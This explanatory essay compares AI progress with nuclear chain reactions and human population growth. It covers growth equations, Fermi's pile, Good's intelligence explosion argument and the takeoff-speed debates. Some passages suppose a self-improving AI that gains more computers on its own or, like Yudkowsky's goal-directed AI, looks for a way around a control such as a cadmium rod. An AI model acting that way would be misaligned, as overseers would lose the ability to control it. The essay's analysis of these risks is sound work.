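# Exponential growth analogies for AI progress and the limits of computation

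## What does it mean to say that AI progress is exponential?

Arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare its progress to a nuclear chain reaction or to the growth of the human population. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits can cause others to split. The human population, for most of history, grew by a higher percentage the larger it became. In both cases, growth leads to more growth. The same now seems true of AI, since companies use AI systems to write code and run experiments for the next ones. If the comparison holds, progress could speed up well beyond its present pace. The usual reply is that no physical growth continues forever, and that computers need energy, materials and time like any other machine.

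Both sides talk about "exponential" growth, but they don't always mean the same thing. In everyday speech the word means little more than "very fast". In mathematics, exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, and it can be slow. Savings at 2% annual interest grow exponentially and take 35 years to double. The doubling time never changes, so a quantity growing at 50% a year takes about 1.7 years to go from one to two, and the same time to go from one million to two million.

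### The growth equation

A feedback loop is a process whose output returns to it as an input. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of a microphone near a loudspeaker. The speaker plays what the microphone picks up, the microphone picks up the louder sound, and the volume climbs. In AI, better systems do more of the research that produces still better systems.

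A short equation covers most of the ways in which such a loop can behave:

dA/dt = c·A^p

Here A is whatever is growing, dA/dt is its growth rate, and the constant c scales that rate. The growth exponent p is the most important term because it determines how strongly the growth rate depends on the current size of A. Doubling A doubles the growth rate if p is 1, quadruples it if p is 2, and raises it by only about 41% if p is ½.

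Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which comes out as c·A^(p−1), and the different cases follow from that.

- When p equals 1, A drops out of the growth rate. The percentage stays the same forever, and growth is exponential.
- When p is below 1, the percentage falls as A gets larger. A keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. With p = ½, A grows roughly with the square of time. With p = 0 there is no feedback at all and A follows a straight line.
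- When p is above 1, the percentage rises as A gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. This is hyperbolic growth, and the doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

Near p = 1, a tiny change in the exponent determines whether growth ever becomes infinite. In Ord's table of growth rates, an exponent of 1.001 produces an infinity at a definite date, while 0.999 never does. Measurements of research productivity are nowhere near precise enough to tell those two numbers apart.

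Ord doubts that any researcher in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He treats the date at which a hyperbola reaches infinity as a sign that the model must stop fitting at some earlier point. Until then, a hyperbola can still be the best description of a long stretch of growth.

The equation is also a simplification. Raising A to a power is convenient, but some other formulas give growth that is faster than any exponential and yet never reaches infinity. Ord's simplest example multiplies A by its own logarithm. He also points out that a quantity growing by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after is accelerating, but if the pattern continued, the quantity would still be finite at every future date. Rising growth rates alone therefore do not prove that growth is hyperbolic. The equation also omits the generation time, which is how long each round of the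 loop takes, and this matters a good deal.

### The ceiling, and a worked example

Nothing in the equation makes growth stop. The standard way to add a stop is the logistic equation:

dA/dt = c·A·(1 − A/M)

M is the ceiling. The part outside the brackets is ordinary exponential growth, and the bracket reduces the growth rate by the fraction of the ceiling that A has already reached. Suppose the ceiling is 100. When A is 1, the bracket equals 0.99, and growth is almost exactly exponential. When A is 10, the bracket is 0.9. At 50, the percentage growth rate is half what it would be without the bracket, and at 99 it is only a hundredth. The resulting curve is a stretched S. It is steepest at half the ceiling, called the inflection point, and yearly gains increase until then and shrink afterward.

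The table below shows four quantities that all start at 1 and grow by 50% in the first year. The linear path adds 0.5 every year. The exponential path multiplies by 1.5 every year. The hyperbolic path has p = 2 and follows the formula A = 1/(1 − t/3), where t is the time in years. The logistic path has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic (p = 2) | Logistic (ceiling 100) |
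|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 3.00 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 3.38 | infinite | 3.35 |
| 5 | 3.50 | 7.59 | – | 7.29 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 57.7 | – | 38.0 |
| 15 | 8.50 | 438 | – | 82.7 |
| 20 | 11.0 | 3,325 | – | 97.4 |

During the first year, the four paths stay within about 0.05 of one another. Someone who measured A with an error of 5% could not tell which path it was on, even though one of them, the hyperbola, goes to infinity two years later. The hyperbola is the first to separate from the others. It takes 1.5 years to go from 1 to 2, another 0.75 years to reach 4, and about another 0.38 years to reach 8. Because each doubling takes half as long as the previous one, infinitely many of them fit into three years.

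The exponential and the logistic paths take much longer to separate. After five years they differ by 4%. The logistic path passes its inflection point shortly after year 11, and by year 20 the exponential is 34 times higher. A higher ceiling would hide the difference for longer, but raising it from 100 to 10,000 delays the inflection point by only about eleven and a half years. The early part of an S-curve gives very little information about where the ceiling is, so it is hard to fit such a curve to a trend that is still rising.

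A constraint of this kind also slows hyperbolic growth. Ord describes a path that speeds up for a while, settles into a faster exponential and then flattens near some upper limit. So we can't tell from the fact that growth must end whether it will accelerate first.

### What is it that grows?

The claim that AI progress is exponential is incomplete until someone specifies how progress is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have gained a roughly steady number of points over time on the Elo scale, which rates playing strength. Their progress is therefore roughly linear in Elo points. But Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Both descriptions are correct, and neither scale is obviously the natural one.

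The same problem affects measures of AI in general. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that a system completes at a stated success rate. Ord notes that the time horizon could in principle become infinite if a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task tested, even though the system might still lack abilities that the test doesn't cover.

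Researchers who model AI progress often count computation instead of trying to measure intelligence. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Raw counts leave out improvements in software, which get more out of the same arithmetic. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute accounts for these improvements by measuring how much raw computation older methods would have needed for the same result. If a company doubles its computation and its software also becomes three times as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold.

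People count large growth factors in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten. A factor of 700 is a little under three orders of magnitude. Over seven years, that is about 2.5 times a year, or a doubling every nine months. Most of these forecasts depend on the rate of software progress, and estimates of it vary widely. Other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5 times a year for small models, which means efficiency doubles every 20 months, to ten times a year for everything that goes into a system, which means it doubles in under four months.

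Effective compute is also an input, whereas people care about what the systems can do. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats about 13 orders of magnitude of effective compute as equal to about four jumps in ability, each the size of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or roughly one jump for every thousandfold increase. If that rule holds, exponential growth in effective compute produces a steady series of jumps, and the question, as with chess, is whether those jumps amount to exponential progress.

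### Good's argument

The idea that AI could speed up its own development predates any AI system able to help with that work. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "explosion" would clearly occur once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Later writers quote the version in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (some bibliographies give 1966). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He also forecast that an ultraintelligent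 machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth).

The missed date doesn't count for much against the argument, which doesn't depend on it. The word "unquestionably" is a bigger problem, because the definition implies that the machine could design a better one, but not that an explosion would follow. A machine with an ability of 1 might design a successor with 1.5, which designs one with 1.75, and so on, with each gain half the one before. Every machine would design a better one, forever, but none would ever reach 2. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that the explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find or some part of the loop becomes a bottleneck.

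Good also left open what would count as an explosion, and later authors have defined the term in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, uses it to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The second definition is more useful because real progress could meet it.

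### Three claims that need separate evidence

Good's argument combines three claims that are better considered separately: that AI progress helps produce more AI progress, that it will therefore speed up, and that it has far to go before it stops. Comparisons with chain reactions and populations tend to combine them too.

The easiest claim to support is that AI progress feeds on itself, because there is plenty of evidence that AI systems contribute to building their successors. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The figure is self-reported, and lines of code are not the same as research progress, but it makes the existence of a feedback loop hard to deny. Little follows from the existence of a loop, however. Cunningham and colleagues remark that most technologies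 arguably have this sort of feedback, and Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. Feedback also doesn't guarantee exponential growth, since a loop with p = ½ has a percentage growth rate that falls every year.

Speeding up requires p to be above 1. Forethought frames the test as whether doubling research inputs more than doubles the output. Answering that requires data on research effort and its results, which are thin so far. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though they think it is getting stronger. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) held computing hardware and human labour fixed and found that software alone drove an acceleration in 49% of simulations. Forethought had put the chance at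 about 50% the year before. Their agreement probably reflects how little anyone knows, rather than a true value close to a half.

Progress can also become faster without changing the shape of its curve. Suppose automated research made everything happen ten times as fast. The exponential path in the table would then rise from 1 to 57.7 in one year instead of ten, but it would still be an exponential with p = 1. Ord warns that such a change could be dangerous even without runaway growth. It would arguably count as an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition.

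How far progress can go depends on the ceiling, not on the value of p. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of programs that already use 50% of a chip's capacity. AI can improve that figure by a factor of two at most, however quickly it learns to do so. Forethought guesses that AI software as a whole has about 12 orders of magnitude of room to improve, with very wide uncertainty. Using up that much room would take 25 years if software improved threefold every year, and 12 years if it improved tenfold. Evidence about the ceiling comes from physics, engineering and comparisons with the human brain, and growth curves from the past few years cannot replace it. The ceiling also affects the top speed of progress. If progress accelerates, a higher ceiling gives it longer to do so, while a low one could stop the acceleration before it amounted to much.

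## What does a nuclear chain reaction show about AI?

Physicists can use just two numbers to calculate how fast a nuclear chain reaction will grow, which makes it much easier to study than AI progress. Depending on those numbers, the same process can fade away, grow slowly enough for a person to control by hand, or explode.

### How fission multiplies

A nucleus of uranium-235, the kind of uranium used as nuclear fuel, can split when a neutron hits it. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and two or three neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape the material, and some end up in atoms that don't split. The rest hit more uranium-235 nuclei and split them too.

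The multiplication factor k is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Some neutrons are lost, so k is lower than the number of neutrons each fission releases. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, his wartime report on the first nuclear reactor, the physicist Enrico Fermi (1952) assumed that each fission released 2.2 neutrons. Only about one of them caused another fission.

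If k stays constant, the number of fissions in each generation follows a short formula:

N(t) = N0·k^(t/τ)

N0 is the number at the start, and t is the time since then. The generation time τ is the average time between a fission and the fissions it causes, so t/τ is the number of generations. When k is exactly 1, the reaction is critical and N stays the same. N shrinks if k is below 1 (subcritical) and grows if k is above 1 (supercritical). After 1,000 generations, a k of 0.99 leaves about 0.004% of the original number, while a k of 1.01 multiplies it by almost 21,000.

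In the growth equation, a chain reaction with a constant k has a growth exponent p of 1, so it grows exponentially, even in a bomb. Its doubling time would shrink only if something raised k or shortened the generation time during the reaction.

### Fermi's pile

In late 1942, Fermi's team stacked graphite and uranium into a "pile" in a racquets court at the University of Chicago. On December 2 it produced the first controlled, self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor*. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium-235. Each new layer raised k, the average number of further fissions each fission caused, because fewer neutrons escaped before hitting uranium. Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held k below 1 when the pile was not running.

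Even a subcritical pile multiplies neutrons to some extent. A few uranium atoms split on their own, and each of these fissions starts a chain that eventually dies out. The average chain contains 1 + k + k² + … fissions, which adds up to 1/(1 − k). That is 2 fissions if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. The team could therefore watch the pile approach the critical point by placing a detector near its centre. These are some of the readings in Fermi's report:

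| Layers | Neutron count per minute | Radius squared ÷ count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | grows without limit | – |

The last column was more useful than the count. In theory the count would become infinite at the critical point, but it is hard to see from a steeply rising curve where that will happen. The squared effective radius of the pile, divided by the count, falls to zero at the same point, and a falling line is easier to extend. Smyth reports in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, that the team used this method to predict that the pile would become critical at about the 56th layer. They built one layer more.

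With all the cadmium removed, k was about 1.0006. At that value, a reaction needs about 1,155 generations to double (the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 1.0006). *Nuclear Reactions*, a set of notes by Denker, a self-declared non-expert, puts the generation time in this type of reactor at about 100 microseconds for neutrons that fission releases immediately. If fission released all neutrons immediately, the reaction would have doubled about every tenth of a second, but it actually took between one and two minutes.

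The reason is that a small share of the neutrons arrive late. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, puts the share at 0.6%. These delayed neutrons come from fragments left by fission, which break down further after about 13 seconds on average. Their delay determines the average generation time, because 0.6% of 13 seconds is 0.078 seconds, nearly 800 times the 100 microseconds that the other neutrons take. At 1,155 generations per doubling, the reaction takes about a minute and a half to double.

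The published figures fall on either side of that. Fermi reported a doubling about every minute with all the cadmium out, whereas Yudkowsky gives two minutes. The difference may come from the term "relaxation time", since Fermi gave a relaxation time of about two minutes. The term normally means the time something takes to grow by a factor of 2.72, which would make the doubling time about 83 seconds, but Smyth defined it as the doubling time.

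Delayed neutrons made the pile easy to control. With a rod one centimetre from its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours, and an operator could keep the pile steady by occasionally moving the rod a centimetre or two. Without the delayed neutrons, Yudkowsky calculates, k would have been only 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as fast as those neutrons arrived. If k had been about 0.6% higher, the immediate neutrons could have sustained the reaction by themselves, a state engineers call prompt critical. Slightly beyond that state, the doubling time falls from over a minute to about a tenth of a second.

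### The bomb

A nuclear weapon operates far beyond that point. Physics Today's *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer* recounts the introductory lectures that the physicist Robert Serber gave in April 1943 to the scientists gathering at Los Alamos. Serber assumed that each fission causes two more and estimated that a kilogram of uranium-235 would need about 80 generations to fission completely.

Serber's estimate of 80 generations holds up, although his arithmetic was wrong. Intel Today's *The Los Alamos Primer* (2017) points out that he overstated both the number of nuclei in a kilogram and the value of 2 to the power of 80. A kilogram contains about 2.56 × 10^24 nuclei, and 81 doublings give 2.4 × 10^24. Denker puts the generation time in a weapon at a few nanoseconds, so all 80 generations fit into less than a microsecond. Most of the energy comes at the end, since only about a thousandth of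 the fissions have happened after 70 generations.

A nuclear explosion never fissions all of its fuel. The heat makes the fuel expand, more neutrons escape through its surface, and k falls below 1. This ends the chain reaction, but only after it has released an enormous amount of energy.

A bomb doubles its fissions more than ten billion times as fast as Fermi's pile did. The bomb's higher k explains a factor of about 1,155, because its fissions double in one generation instead of 1,155. The rest, a factor of more than ten million, comes from the shorter generation time. So even if we knew some equivalent of k for AI, we couldn't tell how fast AI would improve without also knowing how long each round of development takes.

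### From atomic piles to minds

Turing compared minds to atomic piles in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), only a few years after the first pile was built. He was answering the objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He suggested that such a machine resembles a pile below critical size. When someone puts an idea into it, like a neutron entering the pile from outside, the machine responds for a while and then stops. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would probably keep growing until it destroyed the pile.

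Turing thought something similar happens in minds. Most human minds, he wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, seem to be "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A small proportion are supercritical, and in these one idea may grow into a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be supercritical. In his comparison, the ideas multiply but the mind that has them stays the same. Good's 1965 argument added that a machine's ideas could improve the machine.

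Yudkowsky connected that step to a threshold. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from his late 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson about self-improving AI. Yudkowsky predicted that if an AI put much of its output into improving itself, its progress would be "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)". "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very rapidly.

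*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses Fermi's pile to introduce the same idea. Yudkowsky describes k as the return on investment for neutrons, and asks what return an AI would get from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He sketches three possible answers.

- If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". Suppose that the returns to research effort are only logarithmic. An AI that starts with 100 units of work gains 4.61 units of improvement (the natural logarithm of 100). If it reinvests that gain, the total improvement rises to 4.65, and another round adds less than 0.001.
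- If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the economy gradually. AI systems take over a growing share of the world's intellectual work, but no single system contributes more than a tiny part of the total. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year.
- If k is well above 1 and the reinvestment is quick, there is an explosion. Yudkowsky borrows the term "prompt critical" for an AI that can improve itself by rewriting its software or obtaining more existing computers. New chip factories would play the part of the delayed neutrons, and such an AI would not need to wait for them.

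In a footnote, Yudkowsky says he intends no argument by analogy, and that the pile is just a simple process to start with. He adds that a heap of uranium bricks doesn't push a cadmium rod back out, whereas an AI with goals might look for a way around an obstacle. For that reason, he thinks the problem has more in common with economics than with physics.

In the 2008 debate, Hanson had objected to how people choose analogies. Every analogy keeps some details and leaves out others, he wrote, and it fails when the details it keeps have little to do with the question. A hammer's weight and volume matter to someone who has to carry it, for example, while its colour and texture matter only if it is going to hang on a wall. To predict self-improving machines, Hanson argued for using concepts from research on innovation and economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tested over several decades.

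Hanson's objection applies to the pile, though his post doesn't single it out. The pile captures multiplication but leaves out where improvements come from. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The project looked like an ideal feedback loop, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that most tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. In terms of the pile, the team was too small to sustain a chain reaction by itself.

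Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's categories needed a justification too, because putting farming, industry and self-improving AI in the same group assumes that they will behave alike. He preferred to reason from causes. Someone who knows what hemlock does to the body can predict that it will kill Socrates without ever having seen a person drink it. This is a good defence of causal reasoning, but it doesn't help the comparison with the pile, and Hanson's objection is hard to dismiss, until someone understands the causes of AI progress about as well as Fermi understood neutrons.

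### What the comparison supports

The pile shows that a small change in one parameter can switch a system from fading to growing. The 57th layer was made of the same materials as the ones below it, and an observer could not have predicted from the bricks alone that the pile was about to behave differently.

A chain reaction also shows that the speed of assembly is a poor guide to the speed of the reaction. People stacked the bricks over weeks, and the number of neutrons then doubled within a minute or two. With a slightly higher k, it would have doubled several times a second, even with people stacking no faster. By the same reasoning, decades of gradual work on AI don't guarantee that progress will stay gradual once AI systems do the work.

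Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed this point in a 2021 exchange. Christiano expects that slightly weaker systems will come before extremely powerful AI and will already have changed the world a great deal. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky answered that an almost critical pile had also existed, "one hour earlier" than the critical one. A system can have nearly all the ingredients of its successor but very little of the effect. Christiano doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave it about a one-in-three chance.

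Both can find support in Fermi's readings. The neutron count rose almost 300-fold between layers 15 and 54, while the pile was still subcritical, so anyone with a detector had plenty of warning. But the pile produced at most about half a watt on its first day, so someone looking only for useful power would have noticed nothing even after it passed the threshold. If AI research works similarly, the economy may be a poor place to look for early signs. A better place to look would be how much additional progress AI systems generate from each piece of human research, which should climb steeply as the loop gets close to sustaining itself.

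### The jump in explosive power

The analogy probably appeals to people partly because nuclear weapons were a sudden and enormous advance, and they expect the same from AI. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, an article for the research project AI Impacts, Grace (2015) argues that this expectation confuses two different jumps.

The development of nuclear weapons involved two abrupt changes. One was the transition in a single pile from almost inert to highly reactive, on which Yudkowsky bases his comparison. The other was the jump in the power of explosives. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as effective. Grace attributes this jump mainly to the switch from chemical to nuclear energy, two natural sources on very different scales with nothing in between. Older explosives also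 relied on chain reactions, so chain reactions alone cannot explain the difference. AI has no obvious equivalent of a new energy source.

Grace finds that the need for a critical mass explains very little of the historical jump, even if it ruled out small, weak nuclear weapons. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if the power of nuclear weapons had increased smoothly over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

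This criticism makes the argument about thresholds somewhat less persuasive but doesn't refute it, because the argument never depended on the history of explosives. The record of nuclear weapons is no evidence that AI will arrive abruptly, so anyone who expects it to needs a separate reason to think that AI research has a threshold.

### One variable or two?

The amount and arrangement of uranium and graphite in a pile determine k, which affects how fast the number of neutrons grows. The neutrons don't add material to the pile, so their growth doesn't increase k. In simple models of self-improving AI, a single quantity, intelligence, both grows and determines how fast it grows. Critics of the analogy object that these models contain nothing like the pile, whose size determines in advance whether the reaction will take off.

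In the simplest models of self-improvement, growth doesn't depend on reaching a threshold level of intelligence. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky illustrated self-improvement with a wheelbarrow whose speed is proportional to how far someone has already pushed it. The distance grows exponentially from any starting point. The equation dA/dt = c·A^p, where A is intelligence, has a threshold at p = 1, but increasing A doesn't change p. This is a problem for the popular version of the analogy, in which researchers add intelligence until there is enough to start a reaction.

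A model with one variable can still have a threshold if something works against the growth. Fire is an example. Heat makes fuel burn and burning produces heat, but the surroundings carry heat away, and a flame that loses more than it produces goes out. A simple equation of this kind is dA/dt = A² − A. If A starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.55 by time 2. If it starts at 1.1, it reaches 3.05 by then and goes to infinity before time 2.4. AI research probably has nothing like heat loss, because a discovery doesn't disappear when progress slows.

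Real AI development also has more than one variable. Companies decide how many computers to buy and how much research to assign to AI systems, and these decisions affect the strength of the loop much as the bricks affected k. The closest thing to k in current research is probably r, the returns to research effort, which also has a threshold at 1. But a reaction with k above 1 grows exponentially, while progress from fully automated research with r above 1 grows faster than exponentially.

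The objection doesn't make AI look any safer either. A system that improves itself is like a pile whose neutrons add bricks to it. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical in which an unknown effect raised k from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the neutrons multiplied, faster than anyone could insert the cadmium. According to the supplement, part of Chicago would now be an exclusion zone.

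### Nobody has measured k for AI

Physicists were measuring k long before they had a working reactor. Experiments at Columbia University began in July 1941, according to *The First Atomic Pile*, an eyewitness history. Before construction, the team tested samples of the two main arrangements of uranium and graphite and found that k would be 1.067 and 1.039 in infinitely large stacks. When Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches on December 2, 1942, he predicted that the neutron level would climb without leveling off.

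There is no agreed equivalent for AI. Yudkowsky concedes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that we probably shouldn't expect to make precise calculations like Fermi's. He hopes only to answer rougher questions, such as whether self-improving AI can become critical at all.

If Anyone Builds It argues that this ignorance should make people more worried. In an imagined dialogue about a pile that nobody understands, one character sees no reason to stop adding bricks while scientists still disagree about where the danger begins. The other answers that if scientists can't locate the threshold, they don't know enough to continue. The first character also argues that every such process runs into a limit. The second replies, in effect, that a process with a limit can still be dangerous, just as a bullet has a maximum speed and still goes through skin.

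The supplement attributes the safety of Fermi's experiment to his theoretical understanding. His report suggests that constant measurement mattered just as much. The pile became critical at a smaller size than expected, and Fermi concluded that the earlier experiments had probably underestimated k by 0.003 or 0.004, at least half of the margin between a critical pile and a prompt critical one. The team was safe because they checked the neutron count every night and removed the cadmium once a day to see how close the pile was to critical. Theory didn't prevent later surprises. The Castle Bravo bomb released three times the energy its designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of its lithium was inert.

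The reply from ignorance is a good argument for caution, but it can't show that a dangerous threshold exists. During the bomb project, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere. *Nuclear Physics of Alex Zhao's Comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, goes through the calculation that answered him. Even with assumptions that exaggerated the danger, hot air would lose energy at least 1.6 times as fast as fusion could supply it. Heat would cause fusion and fusion would produce more heat, but the loop would be subcritical at every temperature. Before the calculation, it would have been hard to tell whether the loop could never sustain itself or could destroy the world, and AI research is still at that stage.

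## What does the growth of human population show about AI?

The human population grew by a rising percentage for centuries, unlike a chain reaction with a constant k, and is the best-known real case of nearly hyperbolic growth. If AI systems can do research, AI systems and ideas might each increase the other, as people and ideas seem to have done. But the population trend ended, for a reason that its most famous equation left out.

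### The doomsday equation

Biologists often describe animal populations with the logistic equation. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply quickly at first, then compete for food until their numbers level off. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in *Science*, argued that human populations might grow differently because people can communicate, and so can cooperate as well as compete. A population that cooperates closely enough acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger group may be better at reducing dangers and improving living conditions, in which case each additional person would raise the growth rate instead of lowering it.

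To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population spanning almost 2,000 years and fitted this formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. The annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the same number of years, which corresponds to a growth exponent p of about 2.01. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

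When t reaches 2026.87, the formula divides by zero and the population becomes infinite. The paper's title gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, though the paper's margin of error was five and a half years in either direction. The physicist Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. TIME (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to the danger of accelerating growth. He wanted a control mechanism, which he called a "peoplo-stat", to cut the birth rate roughly in half.

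The formula had a good record in hindsight. By the paper's calculations, Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Extended backward, however, it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The table below compares the formula with the actual population, rounded for most years. The 1950 figure comes from the economist Brad DeLong (1998), and the 2023 figure from Yakovenko.

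| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Annual growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.43 | 2.5 | 1.3% |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.89 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.06 | 26% |

As 13 November 2026 approached, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, a report by the Slovenian news outlet 24ur. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026), a report in the Brazilian newspaper Correio do Estado.

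The formula failed much later than one might expect. Critics called the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd" in letters to *Science*, but SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that world population did not begin to fall behind the forecast until about 1993. As late as 1987, *Science* published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in Umpleby, *Papers on World Population*).

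By then, the growth rate had been falling for about two decades. In the 1960s it was around 2% a year, higher than the formula required, so the population rose above the formula's curve. The actual rate then fell while the formula's rate kept rising, but the curve didn't reach the actual population until the early 1990s. Anyone who checked only the total population would have seen the forecast confirmed long after the growth rate had stopped rising.

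### More people, more ideas

Cooperation is a rather vague explanation for accelerating growth. The economist Michael Kremer offered a more precise one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), based on two assumptions. *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (Collins, 2013) summarizes them in plain words.

More people have more ideas. An idea doesn't get used up when someone else adopts it, so a single inventor can help everyone. If each person has the same small chance of making an improvement, a population twice as large will improve its technology at twice the rate.

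The second assumption comes from the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that the food supply limits population. When better technology produces more food, people raise more children, and the population grows until living standards fall back to where they started.

Put together, these assumptions say that the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population, and that the population rises in step with technology. The growth rate of the population is therefore proportional to its size:

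dN/dt = c·N²

A population of 100 million that grows by 0.1% a year would grow by 0.2% a year at 200 million and by 1% at a billion. The equation has p = 2, almost exactly the value von Foerster and his colleagues had found by fitting a curve.

Kremer's population figures, which DeLong reproduces, provide a rough check on the equation. If it were exact, c would be the same in every period. The last column shows the value of c that would take the population from its starting level to its ending level in each period, in percentage points of annual growth per billion people.

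| Period | Population at start (millions) | Average growth per year | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 | 0.03% | 2.6 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 | 0.12% | 1.4 |
| 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04% | 0.21 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.09% | 0.28 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 | 0.21% | 0.39 |
| 1750–1850 | 720 | 0.51% | 0.56 |
| 1850–1900 | 1,200 | 0.81% | 0.56 |
| 1900–1950 | 1,800 | 0.66% | 0.31 |

The growth rate clearly rises over time, but the fit is loose. The rate fell sharply in the first thousand years AD, although the population was more than three times as large as it had been a thousand years earlier. Since then, c has varied by a factor of almost three. DeLong describes Kremer's finding as "roughly proportional", which seems fair if "roughly" allows for deviations this large.

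Kremer also had evidence that didn't depend on fitting a curve. He compared societies that had no contact with one another, so they couldn't share inventions. According to the passage quoted in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*, those that started with larger populations went on to have better technology and denser populations. The model predicts this result, but there are only a handful of such cases, and large societies may have had other advantages, such as better land.

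### How good are the ancient numbers?

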